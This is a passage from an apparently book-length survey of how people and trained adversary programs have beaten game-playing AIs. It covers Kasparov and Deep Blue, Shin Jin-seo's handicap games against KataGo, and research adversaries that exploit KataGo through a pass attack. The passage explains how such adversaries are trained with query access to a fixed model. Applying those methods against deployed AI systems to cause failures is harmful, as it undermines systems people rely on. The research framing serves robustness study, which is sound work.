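Kasparov thought his strategy had worked perfectly in game 1 and never again. He also told the New York Times that the unusual openings had been a mistake because they forced him to play against his instincts. Schaeffer and Plaat agree, noting that both his losses came in openings he knew mainly from the other side of the board. Campbell drew nearly the opposite lesson. He would have advised Kasparov to keep the position closed and avoid standard openings, and thought Kasparov had not done this consistently enough, above all in game 6. Both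 views may be right, since an opening can be difficult for both the machine and the human.

### Why search engines misjudge these positions

The weaknesses people have exploited in search engines come mostly from their limited search depth and the general features they use to score positions.

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the horizon effect in 1973. A program that searches to a limited depth may make useless or harmful moves because they push a loss past the end of its search. Suppose a program playing Black searches four plies ahead, and its bishop is trapped. White needs one move to attack the bishop and another to take it.

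| | If Black makes a quiet move | If Black offers a pawn with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ply 1 (Black) | Quiet move | Pawn attacks a white piece |
| Ply 2 (White) | Attacks the bishop | Takes the pawn |
| Ply 3 (Black) | Quiet move | Quiet move |
| Ply 4 (White) | Takes the bishop | Attacks the bishop |
| Score for Black | −3 | −1 |

The program gives away the pawn but will still lose the bishop. On its next turn, the same comparison may lead it to give away another pawn. Playing out the remaining captures at the end of the line doesn't help here, because the line ends on Black's turn and White's capture is still one ply away.

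In game 2, which Kasparov lost, Deep Blue's search stopped too soon. Its last move allowed him a queen move that led to perpetual check, an endless series of checks that makes the game a draw. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the drawing line was slightly longer than Deep Blue's search could reach. The Chessprogramming wiki calls the position only "possibly drawn". Kasparov missed the line too and resigned. He wrote that he had trusted the machine not to overlook such a thing. To exploit the horizon, a player has to see further than the machine in at least one line and trust his own analysis.

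In closed positions, pawns block one another, so few captures are possible and a plan may take 15 or 20 moves to produce anything. A search eight moves deep gives many continuations about the same score, so small, irrelevant differences decide the move. Campbell told the museum that when he played computers he exchanged as few pawns as possible and preferred a locked chain, which gave him time to prepare an attack and left him far less to calculate.

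Kasparov produced the best-known example in the third game of his 2003 match against X3D Fritz, a version of the commercial program Fritz. After 12 moves, his pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 were blocked by black pawns on b7, c6, d5 and e4. White could make progress only on the left. Black's natural plan was to advance the f-pawn and attack on the right, but the attack would have taken many moves to gain anything. Fritz moved a bishop to d6 and then back to e7, and shuffled other pieces in a similar way. It never moved the f-pawn, and its operators resigned on move 45.

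A **fortress** is a position in which the weaker side cannot make progress but the stronger side cannot break through. Suppose White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file, and Black has only a king, on h8. White is 4 points ahead in material, but the game is a draw with correct play. The pawn has to reach h8 to become a queen, and h8 is a dark square, so the bishop can never drive the black king away from it. A search that relies on counting material would find White 4 points ahead at the end of nearly every line, whether it looked 10 moves ahead or 40.

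Programmers can handle small cases like this one by storing the answers. Hsu's chip held tables for several simple endings, such as king and pawn against king. Fortresses with many pieces are much harder because there are too many to list, and proving that no plan wins is a different task from finding a winning one. Researchers have since used fortresses to test learned chess systems as well.

Early chess programs took whatever material they could get. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls getting into trouble against a commercial chess computer and escaping by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused. Twelve years later, in game 1 of the 1997 match, he let Deep Blue's bishop capture a rook on e2 and took its other bishop on g5. Counting pawns, Deep Blue came out of the trade 1 point ahead, but it had no good squares for its pieces, and Kasparov had two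 pawns on adjacent files with nothing in front to stop them. When Deep Blue's team resigned, those pawns were on f6 and g7, and the one on g7 was a single step from becoming a queen.

Greed was the easiest of the four to fix, because programmers could add terms for what a player gets in return for material. The bishop move in game 2, played the next day, shows that Deep Blue could already account for such compensation when the consequences fell within its search.

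### Matches after 1997

In later matches, human players tried similar ideas against programs that ran on much smaller computers than Deep Blue or, in Hydra's case, on special hardware again.

| Year | Match | Score, human first | Games the human won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik against Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 2 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov against X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 1 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams against Hydra | ½–5½ | 0 |
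| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik against Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 0 |

Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, had better conditions in 2002 than Kasparov had in New York. He got a copy of the program to practise against, and its makers could change little except the opening moves during the match. He won games 2 and 3 by exchanging queens early and building up small, lasting advantages. This was anti-computer play, and again it was good chess. He lost game 5 to a simple blunder and game 6 after giving up a knight for an attack, which is risky against a machine that calculates well.

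The shorter match with X3D Fritz went the same way. Kasparov lost game 2 after blundering in a difficult position, won the closed game described above, and drew the other two. In both matches the human could outplay the program in suitable positions but could not go a whole match without a serious mistake.

Two years later this was no longer enough. Adams, then one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, drew one game against Hydra and lost the other five. In 2006 Kramnik played a newer version of Deep Fritz, which he was again able to study beforehand. He drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. Preparation still helped him reach playable positions, but he did not win from any of them.

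In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest chess program, in an online game with three minutes per player. He locked the position completely and gave up some material, so Rybka evaluated itself as ahead although neither side could make progress. Both players then moved their pieces back and forth. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka scored a draw as worse than its supposed advantage, so as the limit approached it made a pawn move that opened the position. Nakamura broke through and won after more than 250 moves.

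Nakamura's win over Rybka was close to an exploit. The position itself gave him little reason to expect a win, and he got one only because a wrong score led the program to avoid a draw. But a sensible human opponent would have let the game end in a draw, whereas KataGo's adversary loses to amateurs. The short time limit also reduced Rybka's search, so the game is weak evidence of what Nakamura could have done over several hours.

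### The AWAKE trap

In April 2015, the shogi program AWAKE lost to a trap that comes much closer to the strict meaning of an exploit. AWAKE had won a tournament for shogi programs the year before. Its opponent was the professional Chikara Akutsu, and the game was the last of a five-game series between professionals and programs.

In shogi, a player keeps captured pieces and may use a later turn to drop one on an empty square. Akutsu left a gap on his own side of the board where AWAKE could drop a bishop and then promote it to a stronger piece. This looked like a clear gain, but Akutsu could trap the bishop and capture it some moves later, too far ahead for AWAKE's search to detect the danger in time. AWAKE dropped the bishop. Ryoichi Kose, the program's developer, recognised the trap and resigned at once, after only 21 moves counting both sides.

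An amateur had beaten AWAKE with the same trap a few weeks earlier, in a public challenge with a prize of a million yen. The rules of the series did not let Kose repair the program after he had submitted it, and Akutsu had been able to practise against a copy. An opponent could therefore look for errors in private and repeat whatever worked against the unchanged program, without having to be a professional.

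The case is still incomplete by the three-player test, because nobody measured how the trap does against ordinary opponents, who would presumably keep the bishop in hand and continue with a normal game. Leaving the gap weakened the player's position, but probably not enough to lose the game. The trap is an exploit rather than anti-computer play because its success depended almost entirely on one predictable mistake by one program. Kasparov in 1996 and Kramnik in 2002, by contrast, had to outplay the machine for dozens of moves after they got the position they wanted.

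### How much the match results prove

Six games are a very small sample. If two equally strong players draw half their games and split the rest evenly, one of them, chosen in advance, will score at least 4 points in about 19% of six-game matches and at least 3½ in about 39%. Kasparov's 4–2 win and 2½–3½ loss are therefore both consistent with evenly matched opponents. Before the 1997 match, Campbell thought a draw was the most likely outcome. Hydra's 5½ points would occur in only 0.3% of matches between equal players, so that result does show a difference in strength.

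The two Deep Blue matches also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of anti-computer play. Between the matches, IBM doubled the machine's speed, rewrote much of its chess knowledge and prepared new openings, and Kasparov changed his own repertoire. IBM changed the program again during the second match, and Kasparov was badly shaken after game 2. Measuring the effect would require the same player to face the same unchanged program many times, sometimes in his normal style and sometimes in an anti-computer style. Nobody did this with Deep Blue, and IBM retired it after the second match.

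The move lists are better evidence than the scores. They show specific misjudgements, such as a rook and bishop shut in behind their own side's lines or an f-pawn that never moves, which anyone can check with a modern program. They do not show how often the machine would repeat them. Hsu told Horgan that Deep Blue did not always play the same move in the same position, because its many processors worked in parallel and small differences in timing could change the result. A trap like the one for AWAKE needs fewer games as proof, since other people can test the same moves.

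Current engines search much further ahead than earlier ones, but they still have a horizon because no program can search chess to the end from an ordinary position. Closed positions are harder for a human to reach than they were. Campbell noted in 2005 that programmers already used the opening book or the scoring function to steer their engines away from locked pawn chains, even at some disadvantage. Stockfish's neural scoring has also replaced many of the hand-written rules whose gaps Kasparov and Kramnik tried to exploit. Match results can't show how much of these weaknesses remains, because no reigning world champion has played a top engine on level terms since 2006.

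Fortresses are probably the most durable of the old weaknesses. Engines can still show a large advantage in some positions that are dead draws. Fortresses mainly help a human save a bad game, though. A human can win from one only if the engine damages its own position to avoid the draw, as Rybka did.

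## Humans against learned systems in ordinary play

Kasparov had a fair idea of what Deep Blue would misjudge, because chess programmers had discussed the weaknesses of such machines for decades. A neural network has no written rules to study, so its opponents have to discover which positions it gets wrong, either during the game or by practising against a copy.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the most successful Go players in history, played five games without a handicap against AlphaGo, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero. AlphaGo won the first three. It had protected small leads almost without error, so in game 4 Lee avoided a contest of many small decisions. He took secure territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large area in the centre, which made the game depend on whether he could break into that area.

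Lee Sedol won his one game against AlphaGo with move 78, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* calls it the most celebrated move in modern Go. AlphaGo's policy output had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, so its search had barely examined the resulting position.

AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's value output still showed about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 and dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo therefore chose several moves based on an estimate that it was ahead. It then played a series of plainly bad moves and resigned after move 180. Analysts later found that a correct reply would have defeated Lee's wedge, so the move worked only because AlphaGo evaluated the position incorrectly.

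This was still anti-computer play rather than an exploit. Lee had no copy of the program to practise on, and most human opponents would also have struggled to find the right reply under time pressure. He lost the fifth game, and nobody had a chance to try the idea on that program again.

AlphaGo also differed from an AlphaZero-style system because its policy network learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games before improving through self-play. David Silver, who led the project, later described errors like the one in game 4 as delusions. He expected a system trained purely by self-play to correct them.

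Results in games without a handicap seemed to support him. A later version of AlphaGo won 60 online games against professionals without a loss, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After that, humans needed a handicap to compete seriously with the best Go programs.

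### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and White received half a point of komi instead of the usual 6.5 or 7.5, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains in an interview with Lantz in *go lives*. Go programs estimate Shin's starting advantage at about 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%, assuming that both sides then play about as well as the program does.

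Shin had chosen the handicap himself. According to the journalist Son, he told reporters that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but that three stones would make him the favourite. In practice games against programs of this kind before the invitation, he had won none at two stones and lost none at three, as 류 (2026) reports in *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다”*.

Shin Jin-seo says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* that he then trained intensively against a program of similar strength and began to win with a two-stone handicap. He put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight, and at 60 to 70% if he could reach the endgame, when the players settle the last borders between their territories. He added that players could lure a program into mistakes with clever moves in AlphaGo's day, but now had to meet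 it with skill. He planned to avoid fighting and protect the 18 points.

Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and no overall limit.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result for Shin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Lost by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Won by 11.5 points |

In Game 1, KataGo's second stone went three spaces from Shin's stone in the upper right corner, much further than usual. The Korean national team's coach, commentating on television, said he had never seen the move before, according to Segye Ilbo's *[속보] 신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*. Shin thought it might have lost KataGo about a point, but he told Son that it had made a month of preparation useless. Kasparov had upset Deep Blue's preparation in much the same way in 1996.

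Morse says that Shin took the strange move as a sign that KataGo would try to trick him, answered too cautiously, and then played too aggressively to make up for it. He still led well into the middle of the game, but a mistake at move 90 cost him most of his advantage. At move 102 he tried to surround and capture a large white group in the centre. The group escaped, and KataGo captured five of his stones in the lower right. Having once led by 18.5 points, he resigned 28.8 points behind, a deficit larger than the handicap.

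**Game 2.** Two days later, Shin finished much of the board before any fighting began. A joseki is a standard sequence of corner moves that players have worked out in advance and regard as fair to both sides. According to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, KataGo invaded the lower right corner, and Shin chose a complicated variation of the joseki that followed. The sequence lasted until move 53, took about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily credits KataGo with starting the joseki. Both accounts can be right, since each player had chances to choose a simpler line.

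Shin had memorized the sequence while studying it with programs like KataGo, so he could play about 26 moves at close to KataGo's own standard, in a type of position where professionals still make errors against each other. Morse adds that KataGo expected the corner to be hard for its opponent. That is doubtful if KataGo was on its normal settings, because its search models the opponent as finding the same replies KataGo would. On those settings, it would not have favoured a shorter line that left more of the board open unless that line also scored better.

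In the middle of the game, Shin dropped his plan and cut a large white group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily places the cut at move 102, while IBTimes Australia puts it after move 150. Shin said he checked the clock first and would not have risked the cut if he had been short of time. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point during the fight that followed, but he kept 4.5 points of his lead.

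In game 3, KataGo chose yet another opening. While practising, Shin had answered it with one particular move, which led to similar games each time and gave him very good results. This time he thought for 2 minutes 25 seconds and played a different move. He says in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* that he wanted a new path, although KataGo probably knew it and he did not.

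By about move 80 Shin had outlined a huge area from the top of the board to the centre. In the upper right he accepted a small loss to avoid a complicated exchange. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought he did this knowingly, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin kept counting the score until the end. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 99% according to the Korean reports, or below 95% according to The Korea Times.

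### Why two stones were enough

The handicap let Shin lose a little on every move and still stay ahead. In game 2 he gave back 14 of his 18.5 points over his 145 moves, about 0.1 points per move. In game 3 he gave back 7 points over 110 moves, about 0.06 per move. In a game as long as game 2, an average loss of 0.13 points per move would have used up the whole handicap.

Simplifying the position helps with this kind of slow loss because it leaves fewer difficult choices. It also makes a sudden collapse like the one in game 1 less likely. Morse describes game 3 as a controlled slide in which Shin gave up points to get simpler positions later. Lee Sedol had done the opposite in 2016, when he staked the game on one fight. He was playing without a handicap against a program that was very good at protecting a lead, so an uncertain position suited him.

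Most of Shin's strategy was not specific to KataGo, since a careful human would play this way against any stronger opponent who gave a handicap. But one part depended on how KataGo works. Shin told The Korea Times that the machine's weakness was being "too perfect", because it did not take desperate risks even when it was behind. A losing human will often try a doubtful move in the hope that the opponent answers it wrongly. KataGo's search assumes a good answer, so it rates the gamble as a bad move and loses slowly instead. Shin noted in NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* that KataGo had lost game 3 this way, without a major fight.

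It is less clear which human skills made the difference. Morse thought Shin read out sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, while KataGo was better at judging the resulting positions. But Shin had put his chances in a fight at less than one in ten, and fights depend heavily on reading. Game 1 supports Shin's estimate, while game 2 gives some support to Morse's view.

None of this would carry over easily to an even game. Shin told Kyunghyang Shinmun that he could hardly beat a program in an even game by defending, and would have to return to his usual fighting style to create chances. He expected to lose nine out of ten games played in that style, even with a two-stone handicap.

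### Which KataGo did Shin play?

KataGo is a family of networks of very different strengths, and its results also depend on hardware and settings. The online Go platform Tygem ran the program for the match on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which were then about six years old. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that this setup could examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If "variations" means visits, that is about six times the 4,096 visits at which Wang and colleagues judged an earlier network much stronger than any human.

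The match reports do not name the network, so readers cannot tell from them how it compares with the networks in published experiments. KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). This probably helped Shin, because programs usually use the opponent's time to extend their search, and he took hours over each game.

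The second setting affects how KataGo plays when it gives a handicap. Its developers trained it partly on games in which one side searched more than the other, so the network can choose moves that suit a weaker opponent. With this setting on, it is more willing to play aggressive moves that a copy with equal search would refute. Morse says the setting was off, which would help explain KataGo's passive play in game 3.

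But KataGo's odd move in game 1 weakens his account. He took it at the time as evidence that the mode was on, and he still considers the move extremely unlikely without it. The published reports don't settle whether the mode was on. Morse says the sponsors plan to hold the match every year and may turn on both settings next time.

The reports also mention no rule against the cyclic attack. Morse says it played no part in Shin's wins. He thinks Shin could have tried it, but that nobody wanted to see KataGo lose that way. He also thinks it would have failed because KataGo had since trained on such positions, though he describes the most obvious attacks as only "sort of patched". Shin did not test the defence, so the games don't show whether it works.

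### How much Shin's result proves

Professionals already had a long informal record at the same handicap. FineArt, a strong program by the Chinese company Tencent, regularly gives professionals two stones in online games at a minute a move, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of them. If Shin's chance in each game had been only 10%, he would have won at least two out of three in about 3% of such matches. With a 30% chance per game, he would have done so in 22% of matches, and with a 50% chance, in half of them. The result makes it unlikely that Shin had only the 10% chance of a typical professional, but it is consistent with a wide range of higher chances.

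Some of the difference probably comes from the conditions. Shin had hours to think instead of a minute per move, knew well in advance which program he would face and stood to earn 50 million won for each win. He is also much stronger than other professionals and has spent years studying with KataGo. Live in the Future cites a 2022 study in which he chose the same move as KataGo 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals.

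The winning margins are a poor guide to the gap in strength, because the players would have chosen different moves with a different starting score. Live in the Future subtracts the margins from the handicap and concludes that KataGo was about 13.5 points better in game 2 and 7 in game 3. But Shin gave up points on purpose because he could still win without them, and he said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

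### Chess with a piece missing

Chess has no handicap stones, so in a handicap game the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, which is called playing at odds. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method, now has versions made for games in which it starts without a knight, a rook or the queen. Anyone can play them on the website Lichess, and grandmasters often do.

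An engine on normal settings plays poorly when it gives odds, for the same reason that KataGo may have done so in Seoul. It assumes that its opponent is as strong as it is, so when it is a knight down, nearly every line looks lost, and its evaluations do little to favor the one that a human would find hardest. It may even exchange pieces, which increases the human's relative advantage. On the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn), each side starts with 39 points of material besides the king. Without a knight the engine has 36, so the human is only 8% ahead. If the players exchange evenly until the human has 10 points left and the engine 7, the human is 43% ahead.

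In 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon won a six-game match 5–1 against Komodo, a conventional engine that started each game without a knight. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 extra seconds a move. Smerdon exchanged pieces whenever he safely could and kept the position solid, even when a sharper move was objectively stronger.

Leela's developers designed the odds versions to make this harder. They trained networks on positions with the piece already missing and added a setting, called contempt, that lets the search assume a weaker opponent. The program then avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated, even when its own evaluation rates other moves higher. The extra knight still gives a grandmaster good chances in a slow game, but those chances fall quickly when the grandmaster has only a few minutes for the whole game. Grandmasters who do well against it tend to play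 as Smerdon did. They give back some of the extra material if that ends an attack, and they save enough time to play the position well once it becomes simple.

These methods would be just as effective against an ordinary opponent. Exchanging pieces when a knight ahead is good chess, so the results measure how large an advantage a human needs more than how to trick the program.

### Letting the public try

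A handful of professionals playing a few games each will miss many weaknesses. Two video-game systems from 2019 faced far more people. Both relied on playing against versions of themselves, but neither was an AlphaZero-style system, because they chose actions directly from a network without a tree search and could not see everything their opponents did.

In August 2017, OpenAI showed a program that played one-against-one games of Dota 2, a battle game in which each side tries to destroy the other's buildings. The program had learned by self-play and beat several leading professionals. OpenAI then let other players try it at a tournament, and they soon found ways to win. In one trick, the player drew the program's computer-controlled soldiers away as soon as they appeared, then ran around the map with dozens of them in pursuit. This let the player's own soldiers advance unopposed and destroy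 the program's tower, which won the game.

This comes close to an exploit in the strict sense. Running away from the fight works poorly against a person, who would understand what was happening and either protect their own tower or attack the runner's. The program had presumably seen little of this tactic in self-play.

Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team of five. It played about 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, which helps to keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a restricted form of the game that allowed 17 of the more than 100 characters.

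OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April. More than 3,000 teams played 7,257 games against it, and it won 99.4% of them. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams won more than once, and according to reports at the time one won ten games in a row. Such a streak would have been practically impossible for a team with only the average chance of about 0.6% per game, so this team must have been much stronger than the rest or had a method that worked repeatedly, and probably both.

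Players who beat OpenAI Five generally described avoiding full-team battles, where its coordination was very hard to match. Instead, they attacked buildings in several distant places, so that its five characters had to keep choosing what to defend. Human teams use the same tactic against opponents who are better at direct fighting, so it is closer to anti-computer play than the trick with the soldiers was. However, nobody measured how well the winning teams' exact methods would have worked against good human teams.

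DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. It learned first from human games and then by playing against a large league of other versions of itself. In December 2018 it won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). They faced a different version in each game, so neither could find a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next.

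In January 2019 MaNa played one more game, live, and won. He loaded a few strong units into a flying transport and threatened to drop them in AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to defend. MaNa flew the transport out of reach when the army arrived and brought it back when the army left. Its army marched back and forth several times while MaNa built the units he needed to defeat it. A human would probably have left a few defenders at home or built something that could catch the transport.

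DeepMind had changed the system before this loss, so the result is not a direct test of the December versions. Those versions could see the whole visible map at once, while the new one had to move a camera as humans do and had trained for only about a week. But the camera alone doesn't explain why the program repeated a response that had already failed.

DeepMind later entered improved versions of AlphaStar in the ordinary online ranking in Europe, playing anonymously so that opponents would treat them like any other player. The final version won 61 of 90 games against highly ranked opponents and placed above 99.8% of active players. Humans won nearly a third of those games, a far larger share than against OpenAI Five, but mostly because the ranking system matched AlphaStar with strong players, while anyone could enter OpenAI's event. Because AlphaStar played anonymously, few people could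 study its habits and return with a plan.

### The opponents missing from the record

A long winning record is evidence that a system rarely loses to the kind of player it has met. After 60 wins and no losses, for example, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of losing to a similar opponent under similar conditions is below 5%. This calculation assumes that each game is an independent sample from the same pool of players, so it puts no limit on the chance of losing to an opponent who plays in a way that nobody in the pool would try.

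Professionals test an especially narrow range of moves because they have spent years learning to reject those that look bad, which an exploit may require. They also have little reason to look for an exploit when they use the program as a teacher. Morse calls hunting for such weaknesses in KataGo boring and rather rude, since its developers can train it on whatever anyone finds.

People do find individual errors. Morse describes an online group that collects positions KataGo misjudges, mostly complicated questions of whether a group of stones can survive, so that the developers can add them to its training. Shin has pointed out mistakes in KataGo's recommendations when commenting on his own games. But finding a wrong recommendation in one position does not give a player a method for repeatedly reaching such positions and winning from them. Morse believes many more exploitable patterns exist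 and sees no reason they should be simple enough for a human to understand.

He also believes that KataGo is less than one stone, or about 14 points, short of perfect play. This small gap doesn't rule out a successful attack, because he is comparing KataGo with a perfect player who doesn't know its weaknesses, in his words "perfection without knowledge of what KataGo will mess up". An opponent who knew them would not need to play perfectly, and could accept a worse position on most of the board in exchange for one large mistake from KataGo.

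## Computer-trained adversaries against KataGo

Unlike a professional, a program that starts from random play has not learned to reject moves that look bad, and it can play a million games against the same opponent to find out which of those moves work.

A fixed opponent also makes the task simpler than ordinary self-play. If KataGo's network and settings never change, its replies are part of the playing conditions, like the rules. The two-player game then becomes a one-player problem of finding the moves that score best against those replies.

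### Earlier attacks on self-play systems

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this first on simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the robots' control programs by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against one fixed runner. They rewarded the blocker only for winning, gave it no information about the runner's network, and stopped after 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training.

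The new blocker dropped to the ground, stayed there and twisted its body into odd positions, and the runner fell over without the two robots touching. The blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for one trained normally.

The runner's network receives the positions of its opponent's joints, and Gleave and colleagues suspected that this information caused the falls. They replaced it with a fixed, ordinary position so that the runner could not see the blocker's movements. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games, but beat the adversary 99% of the time. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to make the runner fall.

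In a sumo game, where falling over loses at once, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. It did very well against one of three victims but worse than a normal opponent against the other two. Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

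These victims were not especially skilled, and a small change in a robot's movements can make it fall. It was unclear whether the same approach would work against a Go program, which chooses between separate moves and can check each one by searching ahead.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) adapted Lisý and Bowling's poker attacker to board games. They replaced its hand-written betting rules with a trained network and a search that uses knowledge of the opponent. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting player won 90% of its Go games against a private replica of AlphaZero when the replica played without search, and 65% when it used 800 visits per move.

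Nobody had tested that replica against human players. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits indirectly, through comparisons with other programs and with Lee Sedol. Their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly stronger than the best human, depending on the comparison used. The result therefore left open whether the method could beat a clearly superhuman system.

### How the adversary learned

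Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo at about the same time. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Anyone who runs a copy of KataGo has at least this much access.

The adversary's network started with random parameters. Copying KataGo's parameters would have broken the rule about access and might simply have produced a stronger Go player. The adversary's network was much smaller than the strongest KataGo network, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

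In ordinary self-play, a network learns from both sides of every game. Here the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. If it had also learned from KataGo's turns, it would have learned to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also changed the adversary's search. An AlphaZero-style search uses one network for both players, so the adversary would have predicted KataGo's moves using its own network. Instead, on KataGo's turns, the search sampled moves from the policy output of KataGo's network. On the adversary's turns, it chose moves by the usual rule.

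Suppose a trap wins for the adversary (+1) if KataGo ignores it and loses (−1) if KataGo answers it. A search that assumes KataGo will make the best reply scores the trap at −1 and avoids it. If KataGo's policy output gives a 95% chance of ignoring the trap, the adversary's search scores it at 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9, so the adversary plays it.

This version predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. Its predictions are nearly exact, but if KataGo uses 4,096 visits, each of those turns takes about 4,096 times as much computation to simulate, which was too much for training.

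A network that plays at random would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little about how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore arranged the opponents in a curriculum, starting with early, weak KataGo networks. The longer of their two main training runs had 28 stages. The adversary first faced 11 successive networks without search, then the strongest one with search, doubling from 2 visits per move to 131,072. It moved to the next stage once it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages. Early on, it could learn even from lost games, because its training included KataGo's extra targets, such as who owned each point at the end.

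### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary only against versions of KataGo that did not search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest of these. Training took 20.4 processor-days, 0.13% of the computation used to train that KataGo network.

The adversary seals off one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo, far ahead by any normal judgement, passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Tromp-Taylor rules score the board as it stands, and empty areas that border stones of both colours count for neither player, so KataGo gets no points for territory in which scattered stones remain.

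In an invented example, each side has 80 stones on the board's 361 points. The adversary's corner covers 50 points, including 40 of its stones, and the other 40 are spread out so that KataGo has no empty area to itself. The scores before komi are:

| | If the players remove dead stones | With the board as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 50 | 90 |
| KataGo | 311 | 80 |

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in detail. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last stone, its value output always gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

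An opponent needs little skill to find this mistake. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The strongest network did much better against random moves.

A little search also makes the attack much less effective. The adversary won only 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits. When it could predict KataGo's search exactly, it won 88% at 8 visits but 8% at 16. By 32 visits the attack no longer worked. A 2022 workshop version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% against near-superhuman search. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to real matches, and the lower figures in the final version replace that result.

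### The scoring-rule objection

Under the usual human rules, the players would have removed the scattered stones as dead, and KataGo would have won these games. The adversary therefore appears to have won more by exploiting the scoring rules than by playing better Go.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had been trained to play. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and KataGo had used these rules in self-play at least as often as any other set. Wu estimated that they accounted for only a few per cent of self-play, or perhaps 10 to 20% including rule sets that differ only in ways that don't matter here. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier for human opponents' convenience, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off.

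The reply shows that KataGo made a serious error under its own rules, but the objection still limits what we can conclude from that error. The attack poses little threat when KataGo plays under human rules or with even moderate search.

To get round the dispute, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal move left outside its permanently secure territory. The patched version won all 1,000 of its games against the first adversary. It was only slightly weaker than the original in ordinary play, winning 461 of their 1,000 games at 2,048 visits.

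The patch had its own flaw. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones, so both players should leave it alone. If no other moves are left, the patched KataGo has to play there and lose its own group. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary learned to set up such positions. This adversary consistently beat the patched version but lost to the original. A win against the patched KataGo is therefore not enough to show a weakness in the original, so they tested their next attack on both.

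### The cyclic attack

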